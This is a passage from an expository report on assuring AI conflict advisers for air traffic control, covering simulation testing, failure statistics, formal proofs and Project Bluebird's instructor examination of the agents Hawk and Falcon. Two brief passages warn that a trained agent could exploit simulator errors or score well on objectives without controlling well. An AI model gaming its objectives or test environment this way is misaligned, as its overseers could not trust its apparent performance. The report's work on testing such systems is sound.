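Advice can help only if controllers use it, and they use it more when it resembles their own solutions. These are reasonable arguments for conformance, but they do not show that it makes traffic safer. Westin warns that controllers may accept and trust a personalised system regardless of how reliable it is. The follow-up study acknowledges that conformance does not indicate the quality of decisions and may reproduce human errors.

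The MAHALO guidelines are unclear on this point. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that transparency is not required as long as the system is "doing the right thing". But they use "the right thing" as a label for high conformance, which means doing what the controller would have done. If the controller has misread the traffic, a system that conforms perfectly can give the wrong advice.

An adviser that copies a controller's decisions also loses some of its benefit. Suppose a controller would mishandle 10 conflicts in 10,000, and a personalised adviser reproduces eight of those errors. The adviser can then prevent at most two. In the other eight cases, its advice looks like a second opinion in favour of the mistake, which makes automation bias harder to resist.

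Supporters of conformance can reply that a familiar solution is quicker to verify. A controller who often turns aircraft behind crossing traffic knows which third aircraft to look at and what to do if the gap closes. One participant in ARTIMATION was reluctant to use someone else's solution because he might not recover quickly if it went wrong. Participants in MUFASA responded a second faster to their own solutions, which offers some support too. Less checking would also produce faster responses, but participants were quicker even when they rejected their own solutions (6.0 seconds, against 7.2 for a colleague's), and they had presumably looked at the advice they rejected.

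A trial could settle this by giving controllers familiar and unfamiliar advice, with errors planted in each. The table shows three possible results, assuming that 10 in 10,000 advisories are unsafe.

| Adviser | Correct advice accepted | Unsafe advice accepted | Overall acceptance | Unsafe advisories accepted per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar solutions | 70% | 30% | 69.96% | 3 |
| Familiar, and easier to check | 90% | 20% | 89.93% | 2 |
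| Familiar, and checked less | 90% | 50% | 89.96% | 5 |

Controllers accept advice from the two familiar advisers at almost the same overall rate, but they relay two and a half times as many unsafe advisories from one as from the other. Some of the planted errors would have to look like the controller's usual solutions, since a personalised tool would produce errors of that kind.

Medical researchers have already mixed correct and incorrect AI advice in this way. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes experiments in which 80 physicians diagnosed cases with such advice. It traces many of the wrong diagnoses to physicians' failure to monitor their own reasoning while they assessed the advice. No equivalent trial of familiar and unfamiliar advice appears to exist for air traffic controllers.

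Without one, personalising the separation margin and the display is safer than personalising the search for a solution. Cocchioni and colleagues themselves advise against tools that only mimic the controller. They recommend finding the best solution, adjusting it to the controller's preference where appropriate, and explaining the difference when the best solution and the preference conflict.

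## Testing the algorithm in simulation and by proof

Developers can estimate P(unsafe), the share of advisories that are unsafe, before any controller has seen the tool. They need a simulator, thousands of encounters and a way to find the rare encounters that matter. They can also prove, for some parts of a tool, that a specific failure cannot happen under stated assumptions.

### From recorded traffic to unfamiliar traffic

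Testing naturally starts with recorded traffic. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Bluebird's digital twin of British en-route airspace, a simulation built from and checked against records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A plain replay contains few conflicts because the controllers on duty had already resolved them. If a controller turned a jet to avoid a conflict, the recorded track includes the turn and the adviser finds nothing to solve. The tester has to delete the turn and simulate where the jet would otherwise have gone, so the test depends on the simulator as well as the recording.

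It also depends on the log of clearances. Keane and colleagues give the example of "descend when ready" clearances that the system records as "descend now". They correct these by checking the radar data for when the aircraft began to descend.

**Generated encounters** fill gaps in the recordings. The usual method is to draw routes, levels and speeds at random from the recorded traffic. Project Bluebird also asks language models for specific scenarios, such as two aircraft in trail with a third crossing their path. One benchmark in *AirTrafficGen* (2025) asked for traffic in which no two aircraft interact. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed this at four of five scenario lengths and averaged 0.1 interacting pairs at the longest, compared with 1.2 to 1.8 for random placement. In the project's digital twin, the language models place aircraft on a grid with points 20 NM apart. They can make two aircraft meet,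 but the grid is too coarse to control whether the aircraft miss by 4 NM or 9 NM, so another program has to set the exact geometry.

Most random encounters are easy, so the team next searches deliberately for failures. A program varies the wind, the climb rates and the pilots' delays, and keeps whatever brings the aircraft closer together. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) applies this method to a prototype of ACAS X, using reinforcement learning to look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near-collision. The number of failures found this way is not a failure rate. If advice fails when a jet climbs at half the predicted rate, the team still has to check recorded flights to see how often jets do that.

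Tests with degraded data should cover both sides of each limit in the tool's definition. The example adviser may use radar positions up to 10 seconds old, so its advice must still be safe when positions are 9 seconds old and must disappear when they are 11 seconds old. If an advisory stays on the screen past the limit, the tool fails the test, even if the turn would have worked. Testers should also include errors that are harder to recognise, such as two aircraft sharing a callsign by mistake, which can look like one aircraft moving at an impossible speed.

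The team tests the tool on **unfamiliar traffic** last, because the traffic stops being unfamiliar once developers have tuned the tool on it. The team holds back whole days or sectors from training for this test. Project Bluebird trained its trajectory predictor on flights from July to September 2019, so a stormy day in January would be a fair test. Keane and colleagues also suggest grouping the recorded traffic into clusters and treating anything outside the clusters as outside the operating domain. That could catch the earlier case of the 15 diverted aircraft. They warn that applying this method directly to tens of millions of records may take too much memory.

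### What to measure, and how it can mislead

Losses of separation are the obvious thing to count, but a count of zero may only mean that nothing went wrong in the simulated conditions. Carvell and colleagues report that instructors judged two agents unsafe although neither had lost separation. The twin therefore has a stricter measure, called technical safety, which projects each aircraft forward with wide margins for uncertainty and checks whether separation would hold if nobody gave another instruction. A report should give both the number of losses of separation and the technical safety figure.

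**Secondary conflicts** are conflicts that an advisory creates with other aircraft. The number counted depends on when the simulation stops. A simulation that ends as soon as the original pair have passed each other misses a conflict ten minutes later, and one that ends at the sector boundary misses any in the next sector.

Average added distance or flying time is misleading when it leaves out failures. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), a study of small drones, gives the average flight time only for drones that finished without a near-collision. This can make a reckless policy look efficient, because a drone that takes a short cut and hits another is left out of the average. An adviser that responds to every hard conflict with "no solution found" benefits in the same way. Distance also doesn't account for the effect of level changes, since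 a jet sent down from 37,000 to 31,000 feet flies no further but burns more fuel.

Testers can measure **stability** by counting instructions. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained programs to steer two aircraft through an artificial sector. With no penalty for giving instructions, a program averaged 113 per run, many of them alternating between left and right. A penalty reduced this to 14.5, and merging consecutive small turns into single instructions reduced it to 7.2.

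In those runs the aircraft only had to follow their routes. When the program also had to keep them apart, the merged version gave 81 instructions in a half-hour run, or one every 22 seconds. Chen and colleagues estimate that a decision and a radio exchange take about 20 seconds, so a controller who relayed this advice would have time for almost nothing else, even with only two aircraft in the sector. A low count doesn't prove quality either, because a tool that never corrects a bad turn also gives few instructions.

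### The statistics of rare failures

Suppose that each advisory has the same probability p of being unsafe and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For a limit of 0.001, this gives the earlier figure of about 3,000 advisories, provided they are independent and none fails. If some fail, the team needs more.

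| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 7,800 |

The team has to choose the number of trials, n, and the permitted number of failures in advance. Otherwise it could keep adding trials until the result looked good. After changing the software, it has to start again with new encounters, because software fixed to handle a particular encounter will pass that encounter.

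An adviser with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the permitted 0.001, would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing a test of 3,000 advisories with no failures allowed. With 20,000 trials, the team could allow up to 12 failures and still show a rate below 0.001, and the same adviser would pass 79 per cent of the time. Simulated trials take little effort to run, so there is little reason to stop at 3,000.

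Published tests are usually much smaller. In the action-stacking experiments, Carvell and colleagues ran each of two programs 100 times on the task of keeping two aircraft apart. The program that merged small turns had one loss of separation, and the one that chose from a longer list of turns had nine. If both were equally safe, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time, so the difference is probably real for these two programs. But the upper bound on the better program's rate of losing separation is still nearly 5 per cent of runs. The comparison also appears to rest on one trained program of each type, and another training run might have given a different result.

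### Near-copies and importance sampling

The 3/n rule fails when the trials resemble each other. Suppose a team takes 100 encounters and makes 30 versions of each by shifting the aircraft a mile or changing the wind slightly. That gives 3,000 trials, but if the adviser handles one version well, it will probably handle the other 29 well too. With m versions of each encounter and a correlation ρ between their results, the equivalent number of independent trials is roughly

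n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For ρ = 0.5, the effective number of trials is 3,000 / 15.5, or about 194, which raises the upper bound from 0.1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If all versions of an encounter always pass or fail together, the effective number is only 100 and the bound is 3 per cent.

Tests can easily repeat nearly the same case by accident. An adviser that recalculates every few seconds may display the same turn 20 times for one conflict, but this still counts as one trial. In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020), the aircraft started from the same positions in every run. This is suitable for comparing how quickly two programs learn, but a thousand such runs provide little evidence of how a program would perform in other traffic.

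Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for the difference. If a condition has probability P in real traffic and Q in the test, each failure under that condition counts as P/Q of a failure.

For example, one climb in 500 might be far slower than predicted, and half of the advisories that rely on such a climb might be unsafe. P(unsafe) is then 0.001, so 1,000 ordinary trials would contain one failure on average. If the team makes half of the climbs slow, it will see about 250 failures in 1,000 trials. It then weights each failure by (1/500) / (1/2) = 0.004, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.004 / 1,000 = 0.001, with a relative standard error of about 5 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need more than 300,000 trials for the same precision.

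This works only if the team has picked the right danger. The test includes only 500 normal climbs, and even if none of them fails, the upper bound on their failure rate is 0.6 per cent, six times the target. The correction also assumes that one climb in 500 is slow. If slow climbs are twice as common as that, so are the failures that occur in them. A sensible plan uses importance sampling for the dangers the search has found and a large ordinary sample for the rest.

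### Checking the simulator

If a simulator makes every aircraft climb too fast, more trials will only repeat the error. The simulator therefore needs its own assurance argument. Keane and colleagues argue that their digital twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended use, which for now is training and testing AI agents. Their argument has four parts, each of which relies on the ones before it.

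| Part of the twin | What the team checks it against | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The real world | Radar positions arrive about every 6 seconds, and no two flights share an identifier. |
| Virtual airspace | The processed data | Each replayed aircraft appears in the right place with the right route. |
| Trajectory predictor | The replay | The error is small along the track, across it and vertically. |
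| Connection to AI agents | Timing limits and performance measures | Messages arrive complete, ideally within one radar update. |

This division helps locate faults. If a simulated aircraft turns the wrong way, the replay shows whether the route was wrong in the data or the predictor made the mistake.

The predictor needs the most care. Project Bluebird starts from a standard physical model of aircraft performance and adds learned corrections to thrust, drag and speed. It draws these corrections at random to allow for unknowns such as weight, which produces a range of possible paths. The team compares that range with recorded flights held out of the training data. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the simulated times to the bottom of the descent would have to shift by an average of about 32 seconds to match the real distribution. At 2,000 feet a minute, an aircraft descends about 1,060 feet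 in that time, slightly more than the vertical separation minimum, though the difference builds up over a whole descent. Keane and colleagues start by checking whether the distributions look similar and set no pass mark, which may be enough for research, but a safety case would need one.

Project Bluebird had to copy the flight simulator of NATS's training college for the exercises in which instructors graded its agents. Carvell and colleagues tested the copy against recordings of trainees' sessions from November 2024 to June 2025. They gave it the same starting positions, wind and clearances as in the recordings, and compared the resulting paths. Instructors suggested error limits of 2.5 NM sideways and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically, both half the separation minimum, because they thought errors within those limits were unlikely to change which aircraft are in conflict.

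| Exercise | Trainee sessions | Aircraft within both limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100.0% | 0.25 NM | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 NM | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 NM | 37 feet |

The team examined the remaining aircraft by hand to confirm that their errors neither created nor removed a conflict. This check was necessary, and the aircraft within the limits arguably deserved a similar one. If two aircraft are each 2.5 NM out of place in opposite directions, the distance between them is wrong by 5 NM, enough to turn a near-collision into a legal pass. The small mean errors suggest this would be rare.

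The comparison also leaves out aircraft that received clearances the twin doesn't support. Above all, it compares one simulator with another, so it shows that Project Bluebird copied the college's exercises well but provides no evidence about how real aircraft fly.

Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is assured, even for research. It can't simulate holding patterns, and it treats "speed 250 knots or greater" as exactly 250. For operational use, they would set stricter limits, search for failure modes and measure the worst errors instead of averages. They also question whether a team can assure a twin separately from the agents that train in it, because the two may interact in unexpected ways. For instance, a reinforcement learning agent might learn manoeuvres that work only because of an error in the twin.

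### Proofs about collision avoidance

Simulation tests a sample of encounters, whereas formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every encounter in a stated range. The best-known examples in aviation involve ACAS X, which selects its collision-avoidance commands from a large table that its designers calculated in advance.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out the positions from which each command is safe and proved the result with a computer-checked proof. They defined "safe" to mean that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. The proof assumes that there is only one other aircraft, that both fly straight at constant horizontal speed, that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed, and that the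 pilot obeys within a known delay and with a known minimum acceleration.

Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and the command is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The pilot reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity. The aircraft reaches the commanded rate 3.1 seconds later, having gained 39 feet, and gains the rest of the required 100 feet in another 2.4 seconds. The command is therefore safe if the aircraft are still at least 10.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet horizontally, or 15.6 seconds if the pilot takes 10 seconds to react. When Jeannin and colleagues compared their results with the version of ACAS X then in development, they found positions in which the table's command did not meet the conditions for safety.

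ACAS Xu is the drone version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Its lookup table was too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, then tried to prove properties of those networks. Each network has 300 neurons, and each neuron outputs zero or its input, whichever is greater. Checking every combination of these two cases would take 2³⁰⁰ calculations, so their program splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to.

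One property was that the network never rates "clear of conflict" as the best output if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved it for 42 networks, but only for distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds near the top of the range, when the aircraft are about one second from meeting. The program found an input that violated another property. Each proof covers a single output for correct input data, so none shows that a whole flight will be safe.

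A conflict adviser is harder to verify, partly because describing the traffic takes more numbers. The action-stacking program uses four numbers for each aircraft and two more for each pair, or 10 for two aircraft. The same scheme would need 18 × 4 + 153 × 2 = 378 for the 18 aircraft in the example adviser's sector. Errors in wind and speed can also grow for up to 12 minutes, compared with less than one minute for ACAS X. In a proof, verifiers cannot assume that the controller will follow the advice, as they can assume that pilots will follow collision-avoidance commands.

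A more practical option is to leave the search program unverified and prove that a small checker works correctly. The checker would block any advisory whose predicted distance from another aircraft is below 8 NM, unless they are 1,000 feet apart vertically. Checking a turn takes only simple geometry, to compare one new path with 17 others. The checker guarantees a true distance of at least 5 NM if every aircraft stays within 1.5 NM of its predicted position, because the errors of two aircraft can then reduce the distance between them by at most 3 NM. But a turboprop that flies 5 per cent slower than its predicted 360 knots is 2.4 NM out of place after eight minutes. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the predictions, which developers have to test statistically.

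Structured airspace makes prediction easier. In the design by Kent and colleagues, parallel lanes lie 3.5 NM on either side of a route's centreline, so opposite lanes are 7 NM apart. If aircraft stay within 1 NM of their lanes, two aircraft in opposite lanes are always at least 5 NM apart, whatever their speed. The agent's other safety checks use simulation rather than proof.

Some recent designs make proofs more difficult. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts each decision from random noise and refines it by running a network repeatedly. The same traffic can therefore lead to different manoeuvres, and a proof would have to cover the noise and every pass through the network. Models that keep learning from live data also make proofs difficult, because a proof no longer applies once the model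 changes. Keane and colleagues note that such learning is incompatible with current certification according to both European and American guidance.

### Learning assurance and the MLEAP project

A proof about a finished network does not show that its training data were suitable or that it will work on new traffic. Those questions are part of learning assurance. EASA oversaw a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find methods for answering them. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024) describes trials on three examples: transcribing controllers' radio calls, detecting damage on aircraft, and ACAS Xu.

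**Data coverage** concerns whether the data represent the whole operating domain. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking that each contains enough samples. Five inputs, each split into ten intervals, give 100,000 boxes, which is manageable. Ten inputs give ten billion, and 20 million flights, with one sample from each, could fill at most 0.2 per cent of them. Galibert and colleagues found no method that measured completeness or representativeness directly. All the methods needed expert interpretation, and none was enough by itself. They recommend deriving the data requirements from the operating domain, then using the trained model's errors to find what data are missing.

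**Generalisation bounds** limit how much worse a model can perform on new data than on the data used to train it. In a simple version, if training selects one of K possible models using n independent examples, then with 95 per cent confidence

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln K + 3) / 2n)

A small network with 5,000 adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has K = 2¹⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so ln K is about 111,000. With a million examples, the last term is 0.24. The bound therefore allows an error rate of up to 24 per cent on new cases, even for a network that made no training errors. Reducing the term to 0.001 would require about 55 billion examples.

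Galibert and colleagues found that some sharper bounds gave precise results for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. An independent test set is therefore usually more informative, and the 3/n rule applies to it directly.

**Robustness** means that the output stays acceptable when the input changes or contains errors. Galibert and colleagues concluded that current methods can mostly prove it only for small changes around one particular input. For example, a proof might show that the advice remains "turn right 20 degrees" if every position is wrong by up to 0.1 NM. That rules out the flickering advice described earlier, at least near that one situation. It doesn't show that the turn is correct, since a tool that always gave the same bad advice would also be robust. Statistical tests cover more situations but prove less about each, so the project recommends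 using them alongside proofs.

Galibert and colleagues also warn that a figure such as 95 per cent accuracy means little until someone has examined the other 5 per cent. An adviser's errors could be spread over harmless detours or concentrated in slow climbs.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In dense traffic, a recent reinforcement-learning program by Li and colleagues succeeded in 94.1 per cent of runs and had about 59 per cent fewer near-collisions than the next-best program. It controlled one aircraft in an area of 400 by 400 kilometres with three flight levels and about 36 other aircraft, which flew straight along 12 fixed airways at 800 kilometres an hour and never reacted.

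A failure rate of 5.9 per cent of runs is far higher than one unsafe advisory in 1,000, but the two are not directly comparable, because each run involves many decisions and can fail without a near-collision. The simulation also advances in steps of 30 seconds, during which two aircraft flying head-on at that speed get 13 kilometres closer. Li and colleagues define a near-collision as a distance of 200 metres. A simulator with such long steps will miss most near-collisions unless it calculates how close the aircraft come between steps.

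Carvell, De Ath and colleagues list simplifications that are common in this research. Many programs can change headings or speeds but not levels. Few studies limit the number of instructions, and some penalise only actual losses of separation, so the program isn't penalised for leaving no margin in case the radio fails. The action-stacking tests avoided the last two simplifications but had only two aircraft, at one level.

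Language models have mostly been used for related tasks. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, play the controller for a light aircraft on a tour of San Francisco Bay. The models reproduced the form of controllers' speech well but were less accurate on its content. In one run, a model began acknowledging every call with "Roger", and so failed to hand the pilot over to the next airport's controller. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the right frequency and instruction. Adding a transcript of another flight as an example helped, but adding more rules to the prompt generally did not.

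The experiment produced 19,440 replies, but all answer the same 36 calls from one flight, so it is strong evidence only about that flight. Ghazanfari and colleagues did not test whether the models could resolve conflicts.

In the drone study's simulations, language models often let drones come dangerously close, but near-collisions were less frequent after the models were trained on examples of good decisions. Each average comes from ten runs, and a model with no failures in ten runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

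Detecting danger seems easier than resolving it. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026), language models classified traffic near airports without a control tower as normal or dangerous. The best configuration scored 0.964 on a scale where 1 means no missed dangers and no false alarms. The test used 94 artificial scenarios. As with conflict alerts, a larger share of warnings would be false in real traffic.

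*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6 per cent of its attempts, but completed only 53.4 per cent of the tasks on all three attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have completed 38 per cent of the tasks (0.726³) on all three. Some tasks are evidently much harder for the model than others, so repeating a task adds less information than trying a new one.

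## Having instructors grade an AI agent as a trainee controller

Many research tests simplify the controller's job so that a program can attempt it. For example, the network that Mehmeti and colleagues trained flew one aircraft around a no-fly zone to a fixed target. They concluded from its smooth path that it could execute "complex navigation strategies", but the path is no evidence that it could keep a dozen aircraft apart and deliver each one to the next sector at the agreed level. Carvell and colleagues consider such simplifications a major reason why automated decisions in air traffic control still seem distant after fifty years of research.

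Machine Basic Training is an examination that Project Bluebird adapted from the first course NATS gives its trainee controllers. NATS runs the project with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Instructors watch an AI agent control simulated traffic and grade it much as they would a student. The project also calculates automatic scores, but Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* that these scores do not fully capture whether an agent's intentions suit the situation.

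### From a training course to a test

The course takes five months. Students learn about law, weather and aircraft performance, and work through about 30 simulator exercises in Medway, a fictional en-route sector. They use a radar display and paper flight strips, and speak by radio to someone playing the pilots.

British regulations determine what the course must cover. The team took the 39 objectives in NATS's list of requirements that instructors assess in practical exercises, leaving out subjects such as aviation law, which students are tested on in written and oral exams. The team then held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to work out which behaviours an agent should have to show. The list has 64 entries, of which 39 are fully in scope (the match with the number of objectives may be a coincidence).

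| Competency | In scope | Partly in scope | Out of scope | Example of what is out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7 | 0 | 1 | Telling pilots about nearby traffic |
| Controlling | 19 | 1 | 6 | Managing aircraft without a working transponder |
| Planning | 10 | 0 | 2 | Keeping the flight strips up to date |
| Coordination | 2 | 2 | 4 | Resolving a conflict together with a neighbouring sector |
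| Communication | 1 | 0 | 9 | Checking that pilots repeat instructions correctly |

Instructors grade the agent on the first four competencies, but not on communication or the course's sixth competency, human factors, which includes a student's resilience after a mistake.

The scope affects what a grade means. A "satisfactory" in coordination means that aircraft left the sector on terms agreed in advance, and doesn't show that the agent could negotiate new ones. The simulator also lets an agent instruct several aircraft at once, whereas a controller has to speak to them one at a time.

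### The examination

Developers can run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they like. The examination exercises stay hidden, as they do for students. An agent works three half-hour examination exercises while an instructor watches and writes a report. The instructor grades each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.

A certified assessor then reads the reports together and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent passes only if every competency is satisfactory. There is no numerical pass mark. A small, isolated error will probably not fail a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique may. NATS expects students to get mostly full marks, and a single safety error is often enough to lower a grade sharply.

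### How far instructors agree

Such an examination is of little use if the grade depends mainly on which instructor gives it. To check this, the team replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each one independently. Agreement between instructors was 0.59 by mean Spearman's rho and 0.64 by Kendall's W.

Spearman's rho compares the order in which two instructors rank the same runs. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n runs without ties, with d the difference between the two ranks of a run,

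rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose one instructor ranks five runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 3, 1, 2, 5, 4. The squared differences in rank add up to 8, so rho is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6, about the average for a pair of instructors in the study. The two instructors agree on which three runs were better and which two were worse, but not on the order within each group.

Kendall's W measures agreement among all the instructors at once, and reaches 1 if every ranking is the same. If m instructors grade every run, the two measures are linked:

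mean rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

For seven instructors and a W of 0.64, this gives 0.58. The two figures therefore express almost the same finding. W is slightly higher because even random rankings by seven instructors give a W of about 0.14, not zero.

Agreement among the instructors was clearly higher in the real data than when the team repeatedly shuffled the scores at random. This suggests the instructors were responding to something in the runs, but that is a minimal requirement. The reliability of one instructor matters more, because a single instructor observes each examination run. If one grader's reliability is 0.59, a standard formula gives 0.81 for the average of three graders and 0.91 for the average of seven. A developer who wants to detect a slight improvement between versions of an agent should have several instructors grade every run.

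Rankings also don't reflect how strict an instructor is. An instructor who marks everything one grade lower than a colleague produces the same ranking, but might fail an agent that the colleague would pass. Carvell and colleagues also calculated a measure that counts such differences and reported similar results. They found no appreciable difference in consistency between grades for humans and grades for machines, although with 19 runs in total they could have detected only a large difference.

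Instructors can also agree with each other while sharing a bias. They all teach the same technique, and they know during the examination that a program is in control because the team briefs them on what to disregard.

### Hawk and Falcon

Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the examination in January 2025. Hawk follows a decision tree, with one set of rules for keeping aircraft apart and another for shortening routes and reducing the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. Its developers drew the rules from interviews with experts, instructors' comments and training material. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and levels, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust them and search for safe and efficient plans. Hawk's developers later revised the agent, and it took the examination again in August 2025.

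| Agent and date | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well in coordination because its designers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Instructors found its controlling less recognisable because it tends to look for highly optimised paths, while students learn orderly, repeatable ones.

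Hawk's first report on coordination lists three aircraft that missed their exit levels. One missed by so much that it involved two sectors above, and Hawk did not try to make it circle to lose height. A report like this is more useful to developers than a low score because it identifies the fault. The developers gave exit levels a higher priority and changed the rules so that Hawk would identify conflicts and position aircraft earlier. In August every aircraft reached its agreed level, and the assessor praised the early positioning.

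Some of the improvement may be specific to the examination. The team appears to have used the same three exercises both times, and by August the developers had detailed reports on the first attempt. New exercises would have been a fairer test of the revised rules.

In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade association of air navigation providers, Richard Cannon of NATS gives another explanation for the January failures. He says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the examination in real time. He does not name the agent, but he attributes its failure to a lack of processing power and considers the design sound. Hawk's better results in August do not show whether he is right, because its developers had changed its logic, and the project does not appear to have published a second examination of Falcon. Even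 if he is right, the real-time version was the right one to grade, because controllers could only use a version that runs in real time.

Hawk failed only one competency in August, but it was safety, and good grades in the others cannot make up for that. Pepper and colleagues' description of the result as "close to a passing grade" is therefore fair only as a count of competencies.

### Separation maintained and separation ensured

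The assessor recorded no loss of separation by either agent, but both failed because they had maintained separation without ensuring it. The aircraft stayed apart, but they might not have done so with a different wind, a slower pilot response or no further instructions.

Carvell and colleagues illustrate the difference with two aircraft, BAW123 and AEU666. The figures here are assumptions. BAW123 is level at 30,000 feet and needs to climb to 36,000. AEU666 is level at 34,000 feet on a crossing track, and the two will be within 5 NM of each other between four and five minutes from now.

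In a direct climb, the agent clears BAW123 to 36,000 feet immediately. At the predicted 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft passes 35,000 feet after 3 minutes 20 seconds, so it is 1,000 feet above AEU666 with 40 seconds to spare. In a stepped climb, the agent first clears BAW123 to 33,000 feet, then to 36,000 feet once the two aircraft have passed.

| What happens | Direct climb | Stepped climb |
|---|---|---|
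| BAW123 climbs as predicted | Separated | Separated |
| It climbs at 1,000 feet a minute and the radio works | Separated if someone notices within three minutes and stops the climb at 33,000 feet | Separated |
| It climbs at 1,000 feet a minute and the radio fails | Both aircraft are at 34,000 feet after four minutes | Separated |

The stepped climb requires an extra radio call and about three minutes of level flight at 33,000 feet. In a simulation where every aircraft climbs as predicted, both methods maintain separation, and the direct climb uses less fuel and fewer instructions. A developer who relied on those measures would choose the direct climb, which an instructor would mark as unsafe. A simulated radio failure would reveal the problem only if BAW123 also climbed slowly.

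A controller may also be able to avoid the delay. In a companion example of effective controlling, Carvell and colleagues show AEU666 turning to pass behind BAW123, which can then climb without risk of collision.

For Hawk, the assessor counted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, apparently because Hawk assigned the necessary headings only afterwards. Carvell and colleagues do not say which round this comment comes from. If it covers three half-hour exercises, Hawk made one such error about every 13 minutes. Hawk had no losses of separation, but this is much less informative, since zero events in 90 minutes are compatible with a true rate of up to two an hour (3 divided by 1.5 hours). In a short examination, instructors can therefore learn more from errors of technique than from losses of separation. Estimating how often those errors would lead to a loss of separation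 in real traffic requires large simulations with varied climb rates and radio failures.

Whether a program should have to meet this standard is debatable. Controllers learn to ensure separation partly because a busy person can forget the second instruction. That problem does not apply in the same way to a program that rechecks the traffic every few seconds, so the program could perhaps use the direct climb more often without adding risk. But radios can still fail, pilots can still respond late, and the program itself can stop working. The case for the strict standard is stronger for a conflict adviser, because the controller has to issue the second instruction and could forget it.

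Kent and colleagues have built part of the standard into Mallard. Mallard treats two aircraft as in conflict if they would lose separation after a radio failure, even when its current plan keeps them apart. As of January 2026, Mallard had tried only a few of the exercises, and the full examination was still to come.

Carvell and colleagues also plan to turn instructors' comments into numerical objectives that agents can train on. Feedback would then take much less of instructors' time, but an agent could learn to score well on the objectives without controlling well. They intend to have experts assess the trained agents' behaviour, which should reveal this problem if the experts use exercises the agents did not train on.

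### From the training college to a conflict adviser

Neither Hawk nor Falcon uses machine learning. Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents in the project, including some based on reinforcement learning, but report examination results only for Hawk and Falcon. The reinforcement learning programs that Carvell and colleagues tested separately had to keep only two aircraft apart, much less than the examination requires. Developers would also find it harder to correct a learned agent after a poor grade, because a neural network has no explicit rules to edit. Hawk's developers could find the rules behind a missed exit level and change them.

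Even for a student, passing the course leads only to more advanced training. Instructors can also reasonably assume things about a student that they have not seen in 90 minutes, for example that someone who controls well will recognise a strange situation and ask for help, but they have no grounds for assuming this about a program. Carvell and colleagues cite tests of language models on American medical and law examinations as a precedent, and the same caution applies to those tests.

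Other researchers cannot repeat the examination because NATS owns the exercises and keeps them private. They can run agents in similar software using *bluebird_dt*, Project Bluebird's open-source version of the simulator. Carvell and colleagues have also promised an open sector with equivalent exercises. But developers will be able to practise on anything the project publishes, so a credible examination will still need hidden exercises.

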